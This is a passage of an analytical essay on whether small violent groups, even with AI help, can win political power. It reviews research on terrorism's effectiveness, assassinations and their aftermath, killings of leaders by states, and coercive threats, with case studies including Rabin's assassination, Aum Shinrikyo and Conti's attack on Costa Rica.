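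Investigators never definitively established who planted the bombs, but most Russians blamed the Chechens, and the public's belief is what matters for this theory. A bigger difficulty is that Chechen-led militants had also invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan in August 1999, which gave Russians another reason to distrust a settlement. Polls show that opinion hardened after the bombings, but not how much of the change the bombings caused.

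Israeli elections allow a better test because researchers can compare areas that were attacked with areas that weren't. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of this research, describes several such studies. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found that attacks around elections generally raised support for the right-wing parties, which are less willing to make concessions. Support for the right rose most where the violence took place, while attacks elsewhere increased support for the left. Another study found more right-wing voting in areas within range of rockets from Gaza.

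Eric Gould and Klor, by contrast, found that local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, up to a level of violence that attacks rarely reached. Beyond that level, support for concessions fell. Both results could be true, because a voter may want a tougher government and also decide that some land is not worth the deaths. Still, Gould and Klor's finding weakens the claim that attacks on civilians always make a deal less likely.

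Abrahms (2013) considers the evidence fairly consistent. He cites laboratory experiments that agree with the election studies, and Berrebi's summary that deaths from terrorism usually strengthen the less compromising parties. But the change may not last. A study of Palestinians found that Israeli violence moved them towards harder-line factions, but that more moderate attitudes returned within three months. If Israelis react similarly, attacks shortly before an election could have a much larger political effect than the same attacks a year earlier.

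Three days after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spaniards elected the Socialist Party, which had promised to withdraw Spanish troops from Iraq. The bombers may have got the policy change they wanted, but partly because the government handled the attack badly. Many people concluded that the attack had forced a concession, because the governing Popular Party had been ahead in the polls. But according to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, the government's lead had already been shrinking, and it angered voters by continuing to blame the Basque group ETA after ETA denied responsibility. Up to 1.7 million more people voted than might otherwise have been expected.

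### Are terrorists failing because they are weak?

A low success rate may reflect the weakness of the groups that use terrorism more than the effect of the tactic. In a hypothetical set of 200 groups, 100 are strong and win 30 percent of the time, and 100 are weak and win 5 percent of the time, whatever tactics they use. If 20 of the strong groups and 80 of the weak ones choose terrorism, about 10 of the 100 terrorist groups will win, compared with 25 of the others. Terrorism would appear to cut a group's chances by more than half even though it had no effect.

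*The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) compared 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups. Campaigns against civilians won significantly fewer concessions than campaigns against military targets, even after controlling for the strength of the group and its opponent and the scale of the group's demands. But qualities such as discipline and good leadership are hard to measure, and so hard to control for. A disciplined group may both avoid killing civilians and negotiate well, which could explain part of the difference.

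All rebels in civil wars are organised and able to use violence, but only some choose terrorism, so comparing them helps show whether terrorism works. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), the political scientist Page Fortna compared civil war outcomes where rebels used terrorism with those where they did not. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, her results supported Abrahms's finding that attacking civilians makes concessions less likely. She also found that terrorism prolonged the wars, and suggested that it might help an organisation survive at the cost of its political aims.

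Fortna's later paper, *Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?*, tests the idea that weak groups choose terrorism. It covers all rebel organisations from 1970 to 2013 and uses many measures of strength, including fighting capacity, popular support and control of territory. She found no consistent relationship between weakness and terrorism, which she defined as deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians, such as bombing a bus, a definition that excludes assassination. The few rebels as strong as the government they fought did seem less likely to use terrorism, but very weak groups used it no more than moderately weak ones.

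This is good evidence against the selection argument as it applies to civil wars. It is much less useful for a group of fifty, which could rarely fight a civil war. Such a group may attack civilians because they are the only targets it can reach, so the selection argument could still explain much of the failure among the tiny groups that dominate the RAND data.

A group's aims can also affect its tactics. *Extremism and Terrorism*, another study of rebels in civil wars, found that groups trying to change the state's ideology or shift power between ethnic or religious groups were more likely to use terrorism. Governments rarely concede those aims.

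The distinction between terrorists and guerrillas is less clear than the statistics suggest. Berger and Moghadam (2020) report that, of the organisations a major database listed as terrorist groups from 2002 to 2012, all but one had also attacked government, police or military targets. Abrahms classified groups by which kind of target they attacked more often. Under that rule, a group with 51 percent of its attacks on civilians falls in the same category as a group that attacks only civilians, so the data cannot show how well a mixed strategy works.

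### The evidence that terrorism pays

The best-known opposing figure comes from the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that six of 11 suicide terrorism campaigns between 1980 and 2003 had led to significant policy changes by the target state. He called a success rate of about 50 percent "remarkable". E-International Relations gives his later count as seven of 13.

Abrahms objects that ten of Pape's 11 campaigns targeted three countries, Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey. He also thinks Pape counted too little as success. For example, Pape counted Israel's partial withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent during the period. Abrahms adds that the groups Pape credits with victories mostly attacked military targets.

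Pape and Abrahms describe the same withdrawals, but Pape measures whether the group got something, while Abrahms measures whether it got what it was fighting for. If a group demands something like the destruction of Israel, Abrahms's measure makes nearly every partial gain look like failure. Pape's measure counts each withdrawal, so it makes a group that is losing ground overall look successful. Pape's measure is more useful for predicting whether a government will give way under pressure. The two scholars disagree little about the overthrow of governments. In *Does terrorism work?*, Tures (2018) reports Pape's view that terrorists can sometimes extract minor concessions but that modern states are too strong for them to overthrow.

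Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter explain how these gains might come about. They describe terrorism as a costly signal by which a weak group shows that it can do harm and will not give up. They identify five strategies. In attrition, the group persuades a government that the harm will continue until the government gives in. In intimidation, it frightens people into obeying. In provocation, it goads the government into repression that drives people towards the group. In spoiling, it attacks to wreck peace talks, and in outbidding, it attacks to look more committed than its rivals.

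Spoiling, or using attacks to derail peace negotiations, has some of the clearest evidence behind it. In a small sample of negotiations, Kydd and Walter found that the parties reached agreement in six out of ten cases without terrorist attacks and in one out of four with them. A small group is well placed to block an agreement because it doesn't need to hold territory or persuade a government to do anything in particular. But blocking an agreement brings the group closer to power only if the continuing war goes its way.

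Some violent groups also negotiated with governments. Jakana Thomas found that the more rebels attacked civilians during a civil war, the more likely the government was to invite them to negotiate, and the more concessions they were likely to gain in the following months. This suggests that attacks on civilians don't always harden governments. Audrey Kurth Cronin's broader study of 457 groups found that fewer than 18 percent took part in negotiations, and only around a third of the talks produced a peace agreement. These figures suggest that roughly 6 percent of groups or fewer reached an agreement.

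Bruce Hoffman's history of the British mandate in Palestine gives a strong example of attrition succeeding. Jewish militants bombed the King David Hotel in Jerusalem and killed two captured British sergeants. Britain was exhausted after the Second World War, under pressure from the United States, and unwilling to repress the revolt harshly enough to end it. It withdrew in 1948. Kydd and Walter expect terrorism to work better in such conditions, when a government has a declining interest in the dispute, faces limits on its retaliation and has a public sensitive to losses. A foreign power can also withdraw to its own territory, which a government defending its own capital usually cannot do.

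The militants did not take power when the British left, either. Menachem Begin, who had led one of the main armed groups, lost eight elections before winning one, and Tures attributes his success to more moderate positions.

When Peter Krause applied the same standard to the competing studies, most of the disagreement disappeared. He concluded that terrorism mostly fails as a strategy, but that groups pursue organisational goals as well as political ones. Abrahms disputes part of this account, arguing that the real disagreement is between scholars who have tested terrorism's political effects and those who assume from bargaining theory that hurting a government makes it concede.

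### Armed and unarmed movements

The researchers Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied mass campaigns rather than terrorist groups. Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* describes their collection of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent.

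Violence looks more effective here than in Abrahms's study, mainly because Chenoweth and Stephan count only mass campaigns, which most terrorist groups never become. Their explanation for the advantage of nonviolence is also about size. More people will join a movement if they are less likely to die, and police and soldiers are less willing to shoot unarmed crowds.

Chenoweth later extended the data to 2019 in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, covering 303 armed and 325 nonviolent campaigns. Both kinds have become less successful. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010, partly because participation had fallen. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center reports that pro-democracy mass movements have lost in about 90 percent of cases since 2010.

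The 8 percent figure predates two major armed victories. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, and Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Adding them would raise the recent success rate of violence somewhat. But both movements had thousands of fighters and had already governed territory, so they are weak evidence of a small group's chances.

Tures and his students tried to make the comparison fairer by pairing each terrorist group with a peaceful group from the same country or region at about the same time. Six of the 45 terrorist groups (13 percent) achieved their broader goals, compared with 26 of the 45 peaceful groups (58 percent). One pair came from Chile, where the Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front used bombings and assassinations against the dictator Augusto Pinochet, while the Concertación coalition campaigned against him in the 1988 referendum, which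 he lost.

Pairing removes many differences between countries, but the groups in a pair can still differ in size and support. A coalition that can win a national referendum already has millions of sympathisers, and a clandestine group with that much support might not have turned to bombing. The gap between 13 and 58 percent is therefore probably larger than the effect that giving up violence would have for any one group.

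### Attention and survival

These counts leave out other things that groups want, such as attention and support. *The effectiveness of terrorism* notes that terrorism often succeeds if it is judged as a way of communicating. Abrahms accepts that it can attract attention and international support, citing the Palestinians, whose cause reached the international agenda after a series of attacks in the late 1960s. In 1974, two years after Palestinian gunmen killed 11 Israeli Olympic team members in Munich, Yasser Arafat addressed the United Nations General Assembly. Such attention can help a movement with a large constituency gain allies and money, but it is worth much less to a group that nobody wants as their representative.

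Survival is another plausible measure of success, since most groups don't last for decades. Fortna's finding that terrorism prolongs civil wars is consistent with the idea that it helps groups survive. Krause argues that groups may use violence to gain members and outdo their rivals even when it doesn't sway the government. Abrahms agrees that terrorists often have motives other than political change, such as belonging to a close-knit group, but doubts that attacks on civilians help them grow. He asks why, if terrorism is so good at attracting supporters, terrorist groups have so few members compared with groups that avoid it.

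### What better weapons could change

Historical evidence suggests that better tools can bring insurgents political gains as well as tactical ones. *Weapons of the weak* (2025), a study of counterinsurgency campaigns from 1800 to 2005, found that more lethal small arms made guerrillas' hit-and-run attacks more effective and their strategic success more likely. This is probably the best precedent for expecting AI to help armed groups win concessions.

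Guerrilla victories do not conflict with Abrahms's argument, because guerrillas mainly attack soldiers. If AI helps a group strike military targets that it previously couldn't reach, the group may avoid the reaction that attacks on civilians provoke. ISWAP's assaults on Nigerian bases are attacks on military targets. But the guerrillas who gained from better rifles belonged to movements that could sustain a war. A group of fifty with better planning would still have too few people to keep up attacks for years.

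Using AI to kill more civilians would probably make a group less likely to win its political aims. If people judge attackers' intentions by the effects of their attacks, a deadlier attack is stronger evidence that the attackers want to destroy them. Gould and Klor's results are more favourable to violence overall, but they also found that support for concessions fell once violence passed a threshold. A group whose attacks had frightened people into concessions could lose that advantage by killing more of them.

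AI could also help a group explain itself by writing fluent messages in the enemy's language and making its demands sound reasonable. This would address what Abrahms sees as miscommunication. But the Chechen separatists' demand for independence had been consistent and well known for years, and Russians still concluded after the bombings that the Chechens wanted something worse. Better messages might work when a group attacks few civilians or has stopped attacking them, but people would still judge the group partly by its killings.

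Groups that mostly attacked soldiers failed to change any country's political system, so hardened opinion is not the only obstacle. Jones and Libicki offer a simpler reason, that governments have more to lose from broad demands. A government can bring its troops home or give up a province and remain in office, so it may concede if the attacks do enough harm. If the attackers demand the state itself, its rulers have reason to keep fighting through losses that would have made them concede a smaller demand. A more capable small group could inflict greater losses, but it would still have to drive the government out.

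## Does killing leaders change who rules?

A small group that cannot wear a government down may try to kill its leaders. Assassination takes few people, and AI may make it easier to plan. Assassinations have probably changed history, at least in dictatorships, although the British politician Benjamin Disraeli told Parliament after Abraham Lincoln's murder in 1865 that assassination had "never changed the history of the world". It is much harder for an assassin to choose who rules next.

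### Comparing hits with misses

The effect of a leader's death is hard to measure because assassins tend to strike in countries that are already in trouble. Andra Serban and colleagues studied political leaders over the past 200 years and found that rising social conflict makes assassination more likely, according to Binghamton University's *Assassination of political leaders connected to increase in social conflict* (2025). *The Role of Civil Wars and Elections in Inducing Political Assassinations* (Perliger, 2017) examines two other possible triggers. If unrest follows an assassination, some of it would probably have happened anyway.

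In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided much of this problem by comparing countries whose leaders were assassinated with countries whose leaders survived an attempt. They point out that luck often decides whether the leader dies. In November 1939, a carpenter named Georg Elser hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall where Adolf Hitler was due to speak. Bad weather forced Hitler to return to Berlin by train instead of by plane, so he finished early and left 13 minutes before the bomb went off. If luck decides the outcome, the two groups of countries should be similar on average before the attack, and the leader's death is the most likely cause of any difference afterwards.

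Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main comparison covers the 251 attempts in which the attackers used their weapons, and a little under a quarter of these succeeded.

Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt. The effect was still visible ten years later, and later changes of leader were also more likely to follow regular procedures. Assassinations in democracies had no measurable effect on institutions. A democracy has rules for replacing its leader and many other officials who keep the state running, while a dictatorship may depend much more on one person.

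The result for autocracies rests on a few dozen deaths at most, so a handful of unusual cases could shift it. The 13 points also measure the gap between successful and failed attempts, not between a successful attempt and no attempt. Jones and Olken found tentative signs that a failed attempt makes an autocracy slightly less likely to move toward democracy, perhaps because the ruler cracks down. If that effect is real, an attempt is more likely to lower the chance of democracy slightly than to raise it substantially, because about three in four serious attempts fail.

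The effects on war were less clear. Killing a leader tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that it shortened large ones.

This is the best evidence that one person with a weapon can change how a country is governed. A move to democracy is a political success for an assassin who wants to end a dictatorship, but it is little use to one who wants to rule next, because a new democracy chooses its leaders by election. If AI made every serious attempt succeed and nothing else changed, about four times as many leaders would die, but the odds of what happens after each death would stay the same.

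Iqbal and Zorn (2008) examined political unrest, instability and civil war after every assassination of a head of state from 1952 to 1997. Assassinations caused the most instability in countries where succession was informal and unregulated. Arie Perliger reported in *The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (2015), which covers 1946 to 2013, that countries tended to become less democratic and more violent after a head of state was assassinated. This seems to contradict Jones and Olken, but Perliger did not compare successful attempts with near misses, so trouble that began before the assassinations may explain part of his result. Research using newer and larger datasets has revealed more about the causes of assassination than about its consequences.

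### Who fills the vacancy

When a leader dies, somebody has to take over within days. If the rules name a successor, that person usually takes over, as Roosevelt did after the murder of McKinley. If the rules are weak, people who already control troops, money or a party near the capital have the best chance. By then the killers are usually dead, under arrest or in hiding. The new ruler also has a good reason to punish them, because letting assassins go free encourages further attempts.

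Even an assassin who holds high office can fail to take power. In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at a private dinner. Kim was one of the most powerful people in the country, but he had not secured the army beforehand. The prime minister became acting president. In December Chun Doo-hwan, the general leading the murder investigation, seized control of the army, and he later became president. Kim was hanged in May 1980.

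The assassination at Sarajevo had far larger effects, and the conspirators had even less control over them. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Princip belonged to a small group that wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule, and Serbian officers had supplied their weapons. Another member's bomb had missed the archduke that morning, and Princip got his chance because the archduke's driver took a wrong turn.

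A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and the alliances between the great powers turned the conflict into the First World War. Austria-Hungary and its allies overran Serbia in 1915. Three years later the empire collapsed, and the South Slavs gained a common kingdom under the Serbian royal family. Judged by his stated aim, Princip succeeded, but he had died in an Austrian prison seven months before the kingdom was founded. A Serbian firing squad had already executed Dragutin Dimitrijević, the intelligence chief who helped organise the plot. Emperors, ministers and generals made the decisions that led from the murder to the new state, and millions of people died in the war. The same murder could easily have led to Austria-Hungary ruling Serbia permanently.

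### Did Rabin's killer get what he wanted?

Yigal Amir, an Israeli law student, assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin at a peace rally in Tel Aviv on 4 November 1995. He wanted to stop the Oslo process, in which Israel was handing parts of the occupied territories to Palestinian self-rule. Israel and the Palestinians never reached the final agreement Oslo was meant to produce, and many people have concluded that Amir succeeded. The journalist Dan Ephron argues in detail in *Killing a King* (2015) that the murder had a lasting effect.

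The argument depends on the election that followed. Rabin's successor, Shimon Peres, began with a comfortable lead in the polls. In February and March 1996 Palestinian suicide bombers killed about 60 people, and in May Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed Oslo, beat Peres by about one percentage point. Many Israelis had trusted Rabin, a former army chief, on security, and Peres did not have that reputation. In such a close race, that reputation alone might have changed the result.

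On the other hand, Netanyahu had been level with Rabin or ahead of him in many polls before the murder, and the bombings might have come anyway. Abrahms thinks attacks on civilians like these harden opinion. A month before his death, Rabin told parliament that he wanted the Palestinians to have something "less than a state", so it is far from certain that he would have signed a deal they could accept.

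Yigal Amir assassinated Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 to stop Israel from handing over land to the Palestinians. The murder plausibly made a peace settlement less likely, although nobody can say by how much. But Amir, who is serving a life sentence, gained no say over the government's decisions. Within two months, Rabin's successor, Shimon Peres, had withdrawn Israeli troops from six Palestinian cities, as Rabin had agreed to do. Benjamin Netanyahu gave up most of Hebron in 1997, even though he had opposed the Oslo Accords.

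Yigal Amir's assassination of Yitzhak Rabin worked, to the extent that it did, as spoiling, the use of violence to wreck peace talks, and a large part of Israeli society already opposed the Oslo process. Someone who wants to install a new order needs many people to do specific things after the death, which is much harder to achieve through assassination.

### When states kill the leaders of armed groups

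Even with excellent AI, a small group would probably be less able to find and kill leaders than a major state, which can combine satellites, spies and air power. What states achieve by killing leaders is therefore a useful guide to what a small group could achieve this way. The guide is imperfect because a foreign attack may rally people around their government, and because states do not always care who replaces the leader they kill.

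Most research on states killing leaders concerns the leaders of armed groups, and its results conflict. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) covers nearly 300 cases from 1945 to 2004. Groups that lost a leader were no more likely to collapse than groups that did not, and large, old and religious groups were especially resilient. But governments may put more effort into hunting leaders of the groups that are hardest to destroy, which would make killing leaders look less effective than it is.

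Like Jones and Olken, Patrick Johnston compared successful attempts with failed ones. His *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) covers 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Governments were more likely to defeat the insurgency after a successful attempt than after a failed one, and violence was more likely to fall.

In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. Groups that lost a leader ended sooner than others. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as a group that kept its leader. The effect was half as large by the time a group was ten years old, and had probably vanished after about 20 years. Price thinks terrorist groups struggle to replace leaders because the groups are secretive, violent and dependent on a leader's personal appeal.

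In his results, a young, small group is the type of organisation most likely to collapse when its leader dies. It would be attacking governments, which are among the organisations best prepared for a change of leader. If AI made targeted killing easier for everyone, small groups would be at greater risk than established states.

Israel's war with the Lebanese movement Hezbollah shows how much a state can gain from killing leaders when it also has an army to send. In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many of its senior commanders, then invaded southern Lebanon. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire in November. The killings and the war clearly weakened Hezbollah inside Lebanon. In January 2025 Lebanon's existing parliament filled a presidency that had been vacant for more than two years by electing the head of an existing state institution, the army commander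 Joseph Aoun.

### Iran and Venezuela in 2026

On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. Mojtaba had never held a government position. His written messages have repeated his father's confrontational ideology, as SpaceWar's *Mojtaba Khamenei* describes.

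The strikes changed the distribution of power in Tehran. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes decisions passing to a group of military, clerical and civilian figures, and reports President Donald Trump's statement that the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of leaders. The Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the Islamic Republic, gained influence during the war. In December the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the Guards were "calling the shots" and suggested that they could remove the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei (Gulf News, *'They are calling the shots'*). But Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, sees the new leader consolidating his power and bringing forward hardliners close to him.

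In both accounts, Iran is still ruled by people who were already inside the system. The accounts also suggest that killing one leader after another may make a government harder to break, because each killing may hand more power to soldiers, who are used to replacing the dead, and may spread decisions among more people. The threat does harm the government. Mojtaba Khamenei had still not appeared in public by December, and Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, wrote in July that he had sent no message even for his father's main funeral ceremonies. A ruler in hiding may find it harder to hold supporters together, but the government had survived nine months of this.

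In Venezuela, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. The supreme court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and she did two days later, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). The opposition had a strong claim to office. It maintained that its candidate had won the 2024 presidential election, and its leader, María Corina Machado, had received the Nobel Peace Prize. Machado returned from exile in October, but in late November Venezuela still had no election date.

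La diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) quotes Rodríguez as saying in October, "I come from the system that we are transforming". MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reports that her 180-day interim mandate was due to expire in early July and that it was unclear what would follow. She was still governing almost five months later.

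The United States gained much more in Venezuela than in Iran. Rodríguez took office with Trump's backing and has pursued reforms to attract investment. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that her government has been negotiating a roadmap under which, according to the US State Department, she should leave the presidency in 2027. This is the best recent evidence that removing a leader can give the attacker influence over the successor. But the United States could threaten another operation and offer a new government recognition and trade. A small violent group could perhaps make a similar threat, but it has nothing comparable to offer. Even with these advantages, the United States was working with Rodríguez, who had been Maduro's vice-president and insisted that Venezuela made its own decisions.

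### The June 2026 plot

In June 2026 the FBI said it had thwarted a plan to attack a cage-fighting event on the White House lawn, which Trump attended with senior Republican lawmakers. One of the people charged had expressed interest in targeting lawmakers who had received donations from pro-Israel groups, according to court documents cited in Reuters' *FBI says it thwarted plot to attack White House UFC event* (2026). In July a grand jury indicted eight men for conspiring to murder officials and support terrorists. Their alleged targets included the president, the vice-president and the Israeli prime minister, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies*.

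The plot is evidence of intent, and only to the extent that the allegations are true. All the defendants had pleaded not guilty by September, according to NDTV, which drew on a Washington Post investigation. *FBI arrests 2 more in alleged plot to attack White House* (Gungor, 2026) describes complaints alleging that the defendants hoped to create enough chaos to overthrow the government. One of them allegedly wrote that success could be "the first battle of the second American Revolution".

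The Ohio prosecutor said nobody can know whether the attack would have worked, although he thought somebody would probably have driven to Washington (Smyth, 2026, *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot*, Associated Press). The police heard of the plan because the mother of a 19-year-old suspect called them about his weapons and online contacts. The suspect told officers that he had never met the others and did not know their names. AI appears in the published allegations as a target, since members of the chat group also discussed attacking AI data centres, according to CBS News' *California man indicted following probe into threats against White House UFC event*.

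The Justice Department's summary describes plans for the attack and the escape but none for governing. If the attackers had killed both the president and the vice-president, the Speaker of the House would have become president under American law. Next in line were the president pro tempore of the Senate and then cabinet members in a fixed order.

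## Can threats win lasting influence without governing?

A group that cannot choose the next ruler might leave the present one in office and make demands. If it acquired a weapon or other capability so destructive that the government preferred to give way, officials would carry out the group's wishes. This would appeal to a group of fifty because the government already employs the tax collectors, police and judges that the group lacks. The American economist Thomas Schelling noted in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that a threat can bring about "the exercise of authority by an enemy", whereas force alone achieves only what needs no cooperation from the other side.

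### Deterring and compelling

Brute force has to overcome the other side's strength, so a small group will nearly always lose a contest of force with a state. But a few people can still make a government with a large army suffer badly. As Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not". The suffering helps the group only if the government expects more of it and believes that giving in will prevent it.

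Deterrence aims to keep someone from doing something, while compellence, a word Schelling introduced, aims to make them do something. He explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it, since they would have to choose to hit the car. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to race towards it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but someone trying to compel has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much the other side has to do.

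Having to make the first move is a problem for anyone whose power rests on a single terrible weapon. If they threaten to set off a large bomb unless others act, nobody will believe them until it goes off, when complying can no longer prevent the harm. In a film example Schelling uses, a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is, and the mate laughs because a dead man can't tell them. A group that carries out its one great threat likewise loses its leverage, and police across the country will be looking for it. A harm that the group can inflict in small doses, and can stop, suits compellence much better.

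The target must also believe that the demands will end. Someone who gives in to a threat has little reason to trust that the other side won't demand more. A blackmailer who wants one ransom can at least promise to disappear, but a group that wants influence for five years cannot, because keeping that influence means returning with new demands.

A simple inequality shows how these problems combine. Let D be the harm the group threatens and C the cost of complying. Let p be the chance that the group inflicts the harm if the government refuses, and q the chance that the government suffers it anyway after complying. Giving in is the better choice only if:

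(p − q) × D > C

Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of harm (D) and complying would do 300 (C), and the government puts the chance of an attack at 0.5 if it refuses (p) and 0.1 if it complies (q). Complying then reduces the expected harm from an attack by (p − q)D, or 400, which is more than 300, so the government does better to comply. If the government comes to doubt the group's promises and q rises to 0.3, the reduction falls to 200 and the government does better to refuse, although the weapon is as deadly as before. A more destructive weapon raises D, and with a large enough D even a small gap between p and q would make complying the better choice. But a government may find it harder to believe that a group would commit mass murder over a limited demand, which lowers p. This comparison also leaves out a third option, finding and arresting the group.

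Complying with a threat also hurts a government politically. As Schelling points out, a government that refrains from something can say it never intended to do it, while one that reverses itself under threat submits in public. He also warned against treating a government like a frightened individual. Ministers who have staked their careers on refusing may have nothing to gain by yielding, and the people most afraid of the threat may not be the ones in charge. A leader who yields may lose office for it, and the group would then have to start again with a successor.

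### Threats by nuclear states

No small group has held a proven weapon of mass destruction over a government for years, so the closest evidence comes from states with nuclear weapons. In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. Some threats came from several states at once, which gives 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

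| Challenger's success rate | With nuclear weapons | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% |
| All threats, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Threats against non-nuclear states, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

After adjustment for factors such as conventional military strength and what was at stake, the overall difference is too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but nothing suggests that they help. Sechser and Fuhrmann got the same result with looser definitions of success, including one that counted partial compliance.

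They explain this partly by the limits of nuclear weapons. Most demands are for something the challenger wants to have, such as territory or hostages, which a nuclear weapon can destroy but not seize. Using one would also bring isolation and hostility out of proportion to most disputes. In 1979 the United States could have destroyed Iran, but its threats did not free the hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. A small group with a mass-casualty weapon would face the same problem, without an army that could seize what it demanded.

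A success rate ignores the size of the demand, as the political science blog Duck of Minerva showed with an invented example. If strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and targets accept half the demands in both cases, the success rates are equal although the strong states gain three times as much. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* pointed out that ambitious states and states with dangerous neighbours are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison with other states.

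Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, made a more basic objection. The nuclear-armed states in these data mostly made their demands without threatening to use nuclear weapons, so the comparison tests the effect of having the weapons, not of threatening to use them. They found only ten real nuclear threats of this kind since 1945 and judged that about 30 percent had succeeded. The plausible successes are the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but three successes are enough to refute the idea that such threats never work.

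*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) presents a revised theory that also explains when threats should work. Usually both sides know about the weapons before a crisis begins. States that aren't willing to face them back out early, so those that remain are hard to frighten. A target that discovers the weapon only in the middle of a conflict has had no chance to back out, so a large advantage should count for more. A small group that revealed an unexpected capability would put its target in this position. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example, but it had already lost most of its navy, the Soviet Union entered the war against it in the same week as the atomic bombings, and American troops were ready to occupy the country. A group of fifty might achieve the same surprise, but it could not send an occupying army.

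### What Aum Shinrikyo gained

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo probably came closer than any other private group to having the means for this kind of blackmail. Shoko Asahara started it in 1984 as a yoga group with 15 followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Tokyo recognised it as a religious corporation in 1989. By 1995 it had more than $1 billion in assets and perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The cult was much larger than a small violent group, but only an inner circle worked on weapons. It recruited scientists and gained followers inside the police and the army. The subcommittee's staff concluded that its leaders were willing to kill enormous numbers of people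 to make the cult the supreme power in Japan.

Aum first tried to win power legally. Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in February 1990, and all lost badly. Asahara received about 1,700 of roughly 500,000 votes, and former members told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that even some of his own followers had not voted for him. The cult then set up secret laboratories. In June 1994 members released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. At about the same time, the cult announced its own government with Asahara as "sacred ruler". On 20 March 1995 members attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

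Asahara had learned that the police were about to raid the cult, and he probably hoped the subway attack would cause enough chaos to stop them. The attack was not blackmail. The raids began two days later. Police arrested Asahara in May and about 400 members by October, and between 80 and 90 percent of the membership left. Japan executed Asahara and 12 others in 2018. In November 2026 the country's security agency asked for another extension of its surveillance of the successor groups, according to 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026).

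Aum had something like immunity for several years and extracted money from one local authority, but neither gain came from its chemical weapons. The immunity was mostly due to Japanese law. Officials were reluctant to investigate religious groups, and the 1989 murder of a lawyer who was investigating the cult brought no effective response. The local authority paid Aum to abandon a rural commune after a dispute with the residents.

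Aum never tested whether a government would give in to its weapons, because it denied having used them. A blackmailer has to reveal a capability to make a threat believable, and the police can use that information. A nuclear state can display its missiles because an army protects them. Aum needed secrecy to survive, so it could not make the public threats that might have won concessions.

The ransomware gang Conti, which had perhaps a hundred members, made such a threat. In April 2022 it locked computer systems at Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies. It demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and said it intended to overthrow the government. Its members were out of reach abroad and could do harm in stages, so they avoided two of the difficulties Schelling described. Costa Rica declared a national emergency and refused to pay. The attack disrupted taxes and customs for weeks,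 but the government stayed in office, and Conti broke up within about a month of making its demands.

### The traffickers who changed a constitution

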